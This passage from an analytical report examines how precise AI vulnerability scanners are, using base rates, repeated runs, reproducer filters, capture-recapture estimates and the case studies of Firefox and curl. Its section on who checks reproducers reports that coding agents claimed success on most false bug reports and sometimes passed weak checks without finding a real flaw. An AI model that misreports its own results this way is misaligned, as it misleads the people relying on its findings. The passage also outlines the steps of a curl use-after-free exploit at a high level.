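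Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulation of medical diagnosis suggests that a detector's false-positive rate can fall when code is mature, even though years of repair leave behind unusual constructions that look dangerous but are made safe by a check elsewhere. They modelled a disease, such as diabetes, that doctors diagnose when a measurement passes a threshold. Errors mostly affect people close to the threshold. In a healthier population, most healthy people are far below it and seldom cause false alarms, while the sick are often only just above it and are easier to miss. As the disease became rarer, recall and the false-positive rate both fell, and the likelihood ratio rose by as much as tenfold.

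Wu and colleagues' results offer some support for this pattern in software. The share of call sites that the model flagged varied widely across the 14 other projects they scanned. Because real flaws are rare, the false-positive rate in each project could not have been much higher than that share.

| Project | Call sites judged | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 3,441 | 1 | 0.03% |
| OpenSSL | 20,357 | 20 | 0.1% |
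| FreeBSD | 76,843 | 2,189 | 2.8% |
| ImageMagick | 5,161 | 162 | 3.1% |
| openai-python | 841 | 34 | 4.0% |

OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which provide encrypted connections for much of the internet, are among the most heavily audited programs in the world. OpenSSH contains about 635 suspicious-looking memory writes in machine-generated code, and the scanner correctly dismissed them all. Its false-positive rate there was at most 0.03 per cent, which would meet the second target's requirement if each call site were counted as a function. But FreeBSD is also old and much studied, and the rate there was nearly a hundred times higher. The projects differ in language and in the rules that apply to them, and a scanner that flags almost nothing may also be missing flaws.

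Safe code designed to look dangerous causes many more false alarms. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes a benchmark, half vulnerable code and half safe, from which the company removed samples that models easily judged correctly. Asked directly whether code was vulnerable, 12 models flagged between 41 and 99 per cent of the safe samples. GPT-5.4 had the best likelihood ratio when the prompt asked for proof of an exploit, with a recall of 66.4 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10.1 per cent, a ratio of 6.6. That would give a precision of 6 per cent on the first target and 0.3 per cent on the second. Ordinary safe code should cause fewer false alarms, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a real project.

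The case for lower recall on mature targets is stronger, because the flaws that remain are the ones earlier searches missed. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on 265 known vulnerabilities and found that the ones the agents missed tended to be in larger files. Similarly, Axelsson noted that detection rates in a US military-funded evaluation fell sharply on attacks the systems' designers had not seen.

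Li and colleagues also had the agents search current versions of real projects. Of Claude Code's warnings about one type of memory error, 4 of 15 were false in gpac, a multimedia toolkit, and 7 of 8 were false in bitlbee, a chat program. The numbers are small, and another AI agent judged most of the warnings, with people checking a sample. Nobody knows how many such flaws either project contained, so the difference could come from the base rate, the spectrum effect or chance.

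A forecast for a new target should therefore use a range for each rate. Suppose recall on the second target could be between 20 and 80 per cent, and the false-positive rate between 0.04 and 5 per cent. Expected precision could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 50 per cent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so testers would learn most by measuring it on clean code from the target. The rates may also change by different amounts for different models, which could alter how the models rank.

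### Agreement between repeated runs

Running the detector again and keeping only the functions it flags every time could be an easy way to raise precision. If errors were independent between runs, each agreeing run would multiply the odds that a flagged function is vulnerable by 16. On the second target, precision would rise from 0.8 per cent after one run to 11 per cent after two and 67 per cent after three, but recall would fall to 51 per cent after three runs.

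But the same model reading the same code tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a second run repeats 90 per cent of the first run's true reports and 70 per cent of its false ones. Keeping only the repeated reports leaves, on average, 3.6 of the four true reports and 350 of the 500 false ones. Precision is then 1 per cent, instead of the 11 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small web applications. They work for Snyk, which sells a code-scanning tool. One application contained a function that only printed a user's text and returned an empty list, but appeared to send the text to a database. All 25 runs reported that it allowed SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection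 that Snyk's own tool had missed, and that one was probably real. Because the runs agreed completely in both cases, their agreement could not distinguish the false report from the probably real one.

Across the whole benchmark, agreement between runs did give some indication of whether a finding was real. Of the findings that matched those of Snyk's tool, 85 per cent appeared in all five runs of a configuration, compared with 14 per cent of the unmatched ones. However, some unmatched findings were real. Tal and colleagues also counted an unmatched finding as new if its line number changed between runs, which may make these findings look less stable than they were.

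Wu and colleagues ran their scanner ten times on Pillow. The model gave the same verdict every time on 93.1 per cent of the call sites, but most of these were sites it never flagged. Of the 243 sites it flagged at least once, it flagged only 56 in all ten runs.

Requiring all ten runs to agree would also have discarded real vulnerabilities. Together, the runs found four of the five known flaws that reached the model, but a typical run found only one, so at most one of the four can have appeared in every run.

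Repetition is more useful for finding additional flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) recommends repeated runs because no model in its tests gave consistent results over three attempts. In the Pillow experiment, three runs flagged on average 76 per cent of what ten runs flagged. Keeping every report from every run raises recall but also adds false reports.

Using different models instead of repeating one may not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two answers, a different task from finding vulnerabilities, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. They summarise the overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

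effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These figures describe how uncertain the average vote is, and they can't be used directly in the odds calculation.

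*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. It found more overlap between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies overlapped about as much. Adding weaker models to the panel made the errors more independent, but the majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

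Testers can measure how much a second agreeing report raises the odds that a flaw is real by running the detector twice on code whose flaws they already know. They then divide the share of true reports that recur by the share of false reports that recur. In the example above, this is 90/70, so the second report multiplies the odds by about 1.3 instead of 16.

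## Filtering reports by running them

A vulnerability search can filter its reports by trying to build a reproducer for each one and discarding any report for which none works. Doctors do something similar when they follow a positive screening result with a slower, more reliable test, such as a biopsy, as they usually do before treating a patient. This filtering is the main reply to the base-rate argument, because even when real flaws are rare, most of the surviving reports will be right if the reproducer check almost never passes a false one.

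Suppose the detector from the earlier example sends its reports to a stage that passes 70 per cent of the true ones and 0.1 per cent of the false ones.

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 100 | 5 |
| Reports from the detector | 575 | about 504 |
| True reports that pass | 56 | 2.8 |
| False reports that pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precision before the filter | 14% | 0.8% |
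| Precision after the filter | 99% | 85% |

The second stage has a likelihood ratio of 700, compared with 16 for the detector. After this stage, precision differs by only 14 points between the two targets, but the first target still yields 20 times as many real flaws. Searching the second target costs nearly as much, because the filter has to process about 500 candidates for each. At $5 a candidate, each real flaw would cost about $50 to find on the first target and $900 on the second. With a strict filter, a target's difficulty therefore mainly affects how many real flaws are found and how much each one costs to find.

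This result depends on the filter passing only 0.1 per cent of false reports. If it passed 5 per cent, precision on the second target would be 10 per cent. Both rates must be measured on reports that the detector has already flagged, since the false ones among them are likely to be the most convincing mistakes.

### Mozilla's work on Firefox

Mozilla first tried searching without such a filter. Its engineers had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk Firefox code, but the audits produced too many false positives to be practical at scale.

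The reports Anthropic sent in early 2026 were different because they came with inputs that crashed the browser. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how three Anthropic researchers checked the first bug by hand. By the time they submitted it, Claude Opus 4.6 had found fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files, which led to the 112 reports mentioned earlier. Mozilla's team said it trusted the reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed patches.

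Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Each job ran on a temporary virtual machine and searched one file. The prompt essentially told the model that this part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. The model could run its test cases and discard suspected bugs that it could not reproduce. The wider pipeline removed duplicates of known issues, and engineers triaged and fixed the rest. Mozilla later replaced Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, which was better at both finding possible bugs and building test cases for them.

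Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of the two months before the Firefox 150 campaign's peak.

| Source of the April fixes | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Other internal discoveries | 111 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

The pipeline, running either Mythos Preview or another model, also made about two-thirds of the 111 other internal discoveries. It therefore accounts for roughly 345 of the 423 fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so the monthly total also reflects how much labour Mozilla put into repairs.

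When Mozilla first announced the 271 bugs, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that only three CVE records credited Claude and inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor. Mozilla later contradicted this by rating only 11 bugs low, but it based its ratings on crash symptoms and assumed that an attacker could exploit certain memory errors with enough effort. Ben Asher and colleagues tested that assumption on the earlier batch by asking Opus 4.6 to turn the bugs into working attacks. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, succeeded for two bugs, and only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox. The low number may reflect the model's limits as much as the harmlessness of the bugs.

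Outsiders cannot calculate how strict the filter was without a count of the candidates the harness discarded. They can compare the pipeline with Mozilla's earlier audits, which also searched a hardened browser but produced far too many false positives. Test cases probably explain much of the improvement, but Mozilla also credits better models.

Firefox's defences did affect the search by blocking some attacks. Outside researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with shared objects used by its privileged code, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects. Engineers saw in the harness's logs that many attempts at the same kind of escape had failed. These failures used up computing time but did not become false reports, as should happen when a search with a good filter is run on a hardened target.

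### Who checks the reproducer

Letting a model run code is not enough if the same model decides whether the test worked. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that, because of a quoting error in its command, read the password file on its own machine and mistook it for the target's.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and asked coding agents to build a reproducer for each or say that it was impossible. They compared ordinary agents with their own system, AnyPoC. In AnyPoC, one agent checks the report against the source code, another builds and runs a reproducer, and a third reruns it in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning.

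| System | True reports given a valid reproducer | False reports passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 45% | 96% |
| Codex | 49% | 85% |
| AnyPoC using Claude Code | 65% | 15% |
| AnyPoC using Codex | 64% | 4% |

The ordinary agents nearly always claimed success, even when there was no bug to reproduce. AnyPoC did far better. Even so, its rates would give a precision of only 3 or 11 per cent on the second target, depending on the version, compared with 42 or 71 per cent on the first.

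AnyPoC had already rejected half of the test's false reports in an earlier search, which could make it look stricter than it is. People had submitted the other half to the projects, and AnyPoC passed 17 per cent of those with Claude Code and 2 per cent with Codex, so the selection probably did not matter much. The small sample is a bigger problem for confirming a rate as low as 0.1 per cent. Even if none of the 96 false reports had passed, the true rate could still have been about 3 per cent. Testers would need about 3,000 false reports, with none passing, to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1 per cent.

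Ordinary code can check reports more strictly than a model can. At XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt's team hides a long random string where an attacker should not be able to read it. If an agent returns the string, a simple program confirms that the attack worked. The agent cannot plausibly guess the string, so it has little opportunity to cheat.

When testers cannot plant a string in the target, they must rely on weaker signs, such as a message appearing in a web browser. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases where a model passed such a check without finding a real flaw. In one, he had forgotten to check the type of web address the agent submitted. Testers can demand stronger evidence, but agents will then fail to supply it for some real flaws.

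### Yield and cost on real targets

In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) used similar checks when searching 50 widely used open-source projects. Their system first tries to make a specially prepared copy of the program crash. It then tries to show that an attacker could gain something on a realistic installation, such as access to a protected file. From 17,574 candidates, the system produced 1,212 crash proofs and 510 proofs of attacker gain.

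The cost of each successful proof varied enormously. The last column below divides the total cost of a project by its attack proofs.

| Project | Candidates | Crash proofs | Attack proofs | Cost | Cost per attack proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 251 | 56 | 49 | $62 | $1.26 |
| OpenBSD | 4,118 | 190 | 65 | $612 | $9.41 |
| OpenSSL | 513 | 12 | 1 | $85 | $85 |
| FreeBSD | 3,828 | 180 | 3 | $460 | $153 |
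| QEMU | 460 | 36 | 0 | $148 | none found |

vLLM, a program for running language models, is only a few years old, whereas OpenSSL and FreeBSD have had decades of scrutiny. The difference is what the two-stage calculation predicts, since the same kind of check made successful results much more expensive on the older targets. But OpenBSD is also old and heavily audited, and proofs there were fairly cheap. The programs differ in size, language and purpose as well as maturity. The table also counts proofs that the system accepted, which may outnumber the flaws that maintainers would confirm. Shakevsky and colleagues selected 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVEs when they published.

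### Screening alarms without running them

Other researchers have models filter the alarms of static analysis tools, usually by reading more of the surrounding code. This is much cheaper than building reproducers. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 433 alarms from advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm, while the models cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

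Simple prompts removed only 26 to 52 per cent of the false alarms. The best method also used static analysis to find the conditions required for the program to reach the suspected bug, and asked the model whether they could all be true. It removed 94 to 98 per cent of false alarms and kept 75 to 88 per cent of real bugs, depending on the model.

Precision on the Tencent alarms was between 83 and 93 per cent, but almost a quarter of the unfiltered alarms were real. On the second target, where only four of about 504 reports are true, the same filter would give a precision of roughly 10 to 24 per cent. Reading more code helps a great deal but doesn't solve the base-rate problem. It may be most useful before reproduction, which is the expensive stage. If it removed 95 per cent of the false reports, fewer than 30 candidates would need to be reproduced, although some real flaws would be lost at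 each step.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) found a similar improvement in *Sifting the Noise*, using a collection of small Java test programs. At least one of four static analysis tools had flagged more than 92 per cent of the safe programs, and the best AI agent reduced that to 6.3 per cent. On a separate set of C and C++ alarms, an agent recognised 95.5 per cent of the false ones, compared with 36.4 per cent for the same model given a single prompt. Most of the gain came from letting the agent follow code across files over several steps. But the more aggressive filters also removed some reports of real vulnerabilities.

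Filters can also work well on a benchmark and fail on real code. In *ZeroFalse* (2025), by Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.910 on the same Java collection but 0.372 on alarms from seven real projects, where GPT-5 scored 0.955. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more reliable, but testers should still measure a filter on code like the target's.

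Newer models still made many mistakes at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that searched its own products with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* gives the company's false-positive rate as about 30 per cent. This is almost certainly the share of reports that were wrong, since flagging 30 per cent of all clean code would have produced far more false reports than the 75 bugs the company found. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. Many of the wrong reports may have misjudged how the products were deployed, for example by assuming that an attacker could reach a protected service, which would explain the drop.

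### What a reproducer cannot settle

A working reproducer shows that a program behaves as reported, but someone must still decide whether that behaviour is a bug. Some home storage applications deliberately let their users read any file on the server, so retrieving a string planted there will produce what Dolan-Gavitt calls "a certain kind of 'false positive'". Developers told Zhao and colleagues that two of their reproduced bugs were intended behaviour, though the reports led the developers to improve the documentation. Three of the four reports that curl rejected in November were rejected for the same reason, even though they had reproducers.

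A reproducer can also trigger a fault that no attacker could reach, for instance by calling an internal function with data that the rest of the program would never pass to it. Shakevsky and colleagues' second test is meant to catch such cases. For every 100 crash proofs that passed, only 42 attack proofs did, and no attack proofs passed for QEMU, which emulates computer hardware. Some of the missing attacks were presumably impossible, while others may have been too difficult for the model to build.

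Whether a test's assumptions are realistic depends on the target. AnyPoC's third agent rejects reproducers that need implausible settings. Mozilla lets its model alter Firefox's code when looking for a way out of the sandbox, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who already controls that part of the browser. It is a sensible way to test a layer of defence, but a reader who does not know the rule might think the bug could compromise Firefox on its own.

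Many serious flaws cause no crash. Shakevsky and colleagues describe a remote-login program that let attackers skip the password check, which a memory sanitizer would not detect. Planted strings can reveal some of these flaws, and Zhao and colleagues' system demonstrated one non-security bug in Firefox by measuring that certain code ran 31 times too slowly. Mistakes in an application's permission rules are harder to test for, because a tester must first specify the correct rule. A harness that accepts only memory errors may therefore have excellent precision but miss whole classes of vulnerability.

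Even when a flaw would produce a clear signal, the model may fail to build a reproducer. AnyPoC succeeded for 73 to 79 per cent of the true reports from its own earlier search, but for only 50 to 54 per cent of the true reports that people had submitted. The lower range may be a better guide to flaws in general, since the system's own reports probably over-represent bugs that it can reproduce.

The rate could be even lower on mature code if the remaining flaws depend on rare timing or unusual hardware. Suppose the filter on the second target passed only 20 per cent of true reports instead of 70. It would keep an average of 0.8 real flaws and the same 0.5 false reports, and precision would fall from 85 to 62 per cent. A difficult target can therefore lower precision even with a strict filter, though much less than without one.

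Firefox's later record shows why the discarded candidates matter. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found 81 more vulnerabilities in the autumn. Some may be in code added since the spring, but others may be flaws that Mozilla's pipeline missed, or flagged but dropped because it could not build a test case. CVE counts will not help separate these explanations. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally instead of grouping them, so its totals would rise even if it found no more bugs than before.

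## Estimating how many flaws the target still has

Expected precision and the cost of each finding depend on how many flaws the target contains. Testers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they have to estimate the number from the target's history before they search, then revise it as results come in. The first estimate, or prior, can be wrong by a large factor, as it would have been for curl in 2026.

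### Signs of maturity

Five kinds of evidence are usually available before a search starts.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code age and churn (how much of the code changes) | Old, stable code has had longer to lose its flaws, and new code brings new ones | Age helps only if people were searching |
| Fuzzing history | A fuzzer that no longer reaches new code has little left to find | Most fuzzers notice only crashes and similar failures |
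| Past audits | Experts have removed flaws from the parts they read | An audit covers certain parts and certain attacks, at one date |
| Recent discovery rate | A falling rate suggests that fewer flaws remain | The rate also follows the number of people looking |
| Earlier AI scans | The easiest flaws for a model to find have probably gone | A different model or harness may find others |

In May 2026, most of this evidence suggested that curl had few vulnerabilities left. Stenberg calculated that developers had written and rewritten each line of code 4.14 times on average. They had fuzzed it for years, constantly run static analysers on it, and just fixed the 200 to 300 bugs that AI tools had led them to.

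Two facts suggested the opposite. The project was merging about ten changes a day, any of which could add a flaw. Vulnerability reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026.

### Whether software runs out of vulnerabilities

In the best-known study of this question, *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether software gets safer with age. They took version 2.3 of the OpenBSD operating system, from May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. For each one, they searched the old source code to find the release that introduced it.

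Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in version 2.3. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 2.3, so the old code was not obviously worse than the new code.

People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. The fall was slow, since half of those reported took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models that engineers use to predict how a product's failures decline as its faults are repaired. The only model that fitted the data put the discovery rate at about 19 a year at the start and nine a year at the end. It estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 still in the code.

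Their data also give reason to doubt that churn, the amount of code a release adds or changes, predicts how many vulnerabilities the release introduces. They found no significant correlation between the two, though they had only eight releases to compare. The release with the most vulnerabilities per line had added encryption software, which may have attracted more scrutiny than other code.

Rescorla had reached a less hopeful result in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). For three of the four operating systems he examined, he could not rule out that people were finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter blamed his data, which did not reliably record when each flaw entered the code. But both studies have a more serious weakness, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge about their own. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people were searching, for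 how long or with what skill. If fewer people had examined OpenBSD's old code in the later years, reports would have fallen even if the code had barely improved.

The number of repairs may also depend on how many people are available to make them. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The additional people may have made more fixes possible, or they may have been needed because there were more flaws to fix.

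Later events suggest that a falling rate of discovery can be a poor guide to how many flaws remain. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, although the developers were not necessarily writing safer code. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. Code added since 2020 may account for some of them, but the earlier decline probably reflected what the search methods of the time could still find. The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD in 2026 was also in the code, unreported, for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied.

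Research on fuzzing helps explain how discoveries can dwindle while many flaws remain. For *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again, but each additional flaw requires multiplying the number of machines. If each doubling yields one more new flaw a day, ten more need 1,024 times as many machines.

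They illustrate this with a company whose fuzzers have stopped finding anything on 25,000 machines. The company then runs them on 2.5 million machines, finds five more critical bugs, and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines should then find at most five others. The program would seem nearly free of flaws to the company long before that was true.

Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timing of ordinary runs. They assumed that the machines lose no time coordinating, so extra machines would help less in practice. They also had to discard the starting inputs that projects supply to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, because with those inputs the fuzzer often stopped reaching new code soon after it began. So if a tester runs the project's own fuzzer for several hours and it reaches no new code, more fuzzing of the same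 kind will probably find little.

The exponential increase in effort applies only to repeated use of the same fuzzer. A method that looks for different flaws has its own easy ones to find first. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that this is why fuzzing never "finished" OpenSSL and why each new tool finds flaws that earlier ones could not reach. AISLE sells an AI vulnerability finder, so it benefits from this argument, but curl's later record supports it.

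### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish appear in a second. Testers can estimate the number of flaws in a target the same way, by running two scanners and counting the flaws that both find.

Suppose one scanner finds 20 real flaws and another finds 15, with five in common. The first scanner caught five of the 15 flaws found by the second, so its recall is about one third. If 20 flaws are a third of the total, the target has about 60:

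total flaws ≈ (first count × second count) ÷ number in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60

The scanners have found 30 different flaws out of an estimated 60, so about 30 remain. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on the number of flaws that both scanners found, which is only five. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 55, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 39 to 100.

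Both scanners must search the same frozen snapshot, and the tester must remove false reports before calculating the estimate. If five of the first scanner's unmatched findings were false, each scanner would have 15 real findings, with 5 in common, and the correct estimate would be (15 × 15) ÷ 5, or 45. The tester also needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. A strict rule counts fewer reports as matches, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

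The calculation also assumes that the second scanner is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than any other flaw. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easier for every scanner to find. The table shows a target with 300 flaws that would, on average, produce the same result.

| | In the target | First scanner finds | Second scanner finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4.8 |
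| Hard flaws | 280 | 8 | 7 | 0.2 |
| All flaws | 300 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Nearly all of the overlap comes from the 20 easy flaws. Together, the two scanners find 15 of the hard ones, but they almost never find the same one, so the formula gives 60 when the true number is 300. Language models tend to make the same mistakes and may well miss the same flaws, so an estimate from two models is better read as a rough minimum.

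Pairing a model with a fuzzer would reduce the shared tendency to find the same kinds of flaws, but it could make the estimate too high instead. If one tool finds mainly memory errors and the other mainly leaked passwords, their findings will overlap very little even if each has found most of the flaws of its own kind. Testers can limit this error by making a separate estimate for each kind of flaw.

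Developers normally repair the first scanner's findings before anyone runs the second, so the scanners cannot overlap. In that case, the tester can use the fall in the count instead. If the first scan finds 30 flaws and an equally thorough second scan finds 15 new ones, each scan is apparently catching half of what is there, and the original total was about 60:

total flaws ≈ first count² ÷ (first count − second count) = 900 ÷ 15 = 60

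This method needs equal effort in both scans, and it fails if the second scan finds as many flaws as the first. It also underestimates the total when some flaws are harder to find than others, because the first scan removes the easy ones.

### Curl's confirmation rates

Curl has published unusually detailed figures on the vulnerability reports it receives, so it is a good place to test these ideas.

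| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | 477 | 15.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | Over twice the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |

The first row comes from Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, the second from his *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) and the third from his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The first rate is based on 477 reports, so it is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 19 per cent. The second is much less precise, because two reports a week makes only about 50 in half a year, and 5 per cent of those is two or three confirmed vulnerabilities. If three of 52 reports were confirmed, the interval would be about 1 to 16 per cent.

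Between 2025 and 2026, the reporters changed far more than curl's code did, so the low rate in 2025 doesn't show that curl had nearly run out of vulnerabilities. About a fifth of the 2025 submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, plausible text about flaws that did not exist. By spring 2026, curl had stopped paying for reports. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI use, but most were now competent.

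The share of reports that described vulnerabilities is similar at either end of the table, but the share that described other bugs rose. It was 19.4 per cent before 2025, and Stenberg reported in November that it was about 43 per cent in 2026. Reports of real defects of either kind therefore rose from about 35 per cent of the total to nearly 60 per cent.

The number of confirmed vulnerabilities changed the most. Curl confirmed 73 from the 477 reports over five and a half years, and 81 in less than eleven months of 2026, about seven times the earlier pace. A confirmation rate measures how good the reports are, but it cannot show how many flaws the target has because it leaves out the number of reports and the flaws nobody reported.

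Even people who knew curl well underestimated how many flaws were left to find. In spring, Stenberg thought that the project might publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026. In *Daniel's week* of 12 June, he projected more than 70. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities with weeks of the year remaining.

### Three rounds of AI scanning

Before May, curl's developers had used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. These tools had led to the 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The Mythos Preview report arrived on 6 May. In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl with OpenAI, presumably using its models.

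| Search | Findings | Accepted as vulnerabilities | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI tools, 8 to 10 months | No public total | Probably a dozen or more | Cannot be calculated |
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 called confirmed | 1 | 0.5% to 72% |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 issues | 1 by 12 June | 0.1% to 23% |

The intervals show how little a handful of findings can establish. One correct finding out of five is compatible with any true precision from 0.5 to 72 per cent. If the precision were lower, even one correct finding would be surprising, and if it were higher, it would be surprising to see only one.

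The intervals around one in five for Mythos and one in 22 for Trail of Bits overlap, and the two counts cover different kinds of findings. Trail of Bits listed issues of varying severity, while the five Mythos findings were only those its report called confirmed vulnerabilities. The Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, by Stenberg's count. Including these lowers its share of accepted vulnerabilities to about 4 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent for Trail of Bits.

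Of the four rejected Mythos findings, three described limits already stated in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg found almost no false positives among the other bugs in the report. He concluded that the easier bugs were gone, and that the model was perhaps a little better than earlier tools, but not enough to matter much. AISLE, a competitor with its own findings in curl, agreed that the low yield was no surprise, saying in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that "the easy bugs are long gone" and that the remaining ones were in old protocol code, reused connections and other places that developers easily forget.

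A low yield can mean that the code had few flaws or that the scan missed most of the flaws that were there. It's impossible to tell which from the five findings and their interval, because they cover only what the scan reported. The flaws that other people later found in the same code are better evidence.

### What the code contained in May

For each vulnerability, curl's maintainers work out which release introduced it. They released version 8.20.0 on 29 April, a week before the Mythos report arrived. The report covered a development version that Stenberg does not identify, so 8.20.0 is a close but imperfect substitute for the code it covered.

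After the June release, curl's list for version 8.20.0 had 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and the rest low. By mid-November, curl's table of all versions listed 46 for 8.20.0. The scan's one accepted finding is probably among them. If so, and if the scanned code contained the other 45, the scan found about 2 per cent of the vulnerabilities now known, and a smaller share of the total if others remain undiscovered. Its report may also have listed as ordinary bugs some flaws that the team later accepted as vulnerabilities, which would raise the figure.

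Half of the first 18 flaws came from recent changes, in version 8 releases, but others were very old. One dates from version 7.7, about 25 years ago. It let curl reuse a connection after a program had changed the settings for its identity certificate, so a request could go out under the wrong identity. An AISLE researcher reported it, according to curl's published vulnerability data.

The scan did especially badly on memory errors. Its report listed zero memory-safety vulnerabilities and included HTTP/1, HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, the three main versions of the web's transfer protocol, among the parts it had covered. Version 8.20.0 already contained at least seven memory errors that the team later confirmed.

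| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 stream priorities, CVE-2026-10536 | 7.88.0 to 8.20.0 | Low | AISLE |
| Pausing a transfer, CVE-2026-9080 | 8.13.0 to 8.20.0 | Low | AISLE |
| SASL login, CVE-2026-8925 | 8.15.0 to 8.20.0 | Medium | AISLE |
| HTTP/2 server push, CVE-2026-18924 | 7.44.0 to 8.21.0 | Low | Stephan Zeisberg |
| FTP wildcards, CVE-2026-92388 | 7.21.0 to 8.22.0 | Low | AISLE |
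| WebSocket uploads, CVE-2026-107928 | 7.86.0 to 8.22.0 | Low | Anthropic |
| HTTP/2 uploads, CVE-2026-92392 | 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 | High | Anthropic |

The last of these is one of only three vulnerabilities that curl has rated high since 2021. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) gives the affected versions. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains how a malicious server could use it against a program that uploads a file:

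1. The server stalls the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, leaving the connection open.
2. The program frees the memory that held curl's record of the transfer, but curl keeps a pointer to it.
3. As the program shuts down, curl downloads more data from the server, which can land in the freed memory.
4. Curl follows the old pointer and treats the server's data as its own record, including the address of the next code to run.

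The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) notes that the demonstration worked only under strict conditions. For example, the upload must be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. Stenberg thinks a real attempt would most likely just crash the program.

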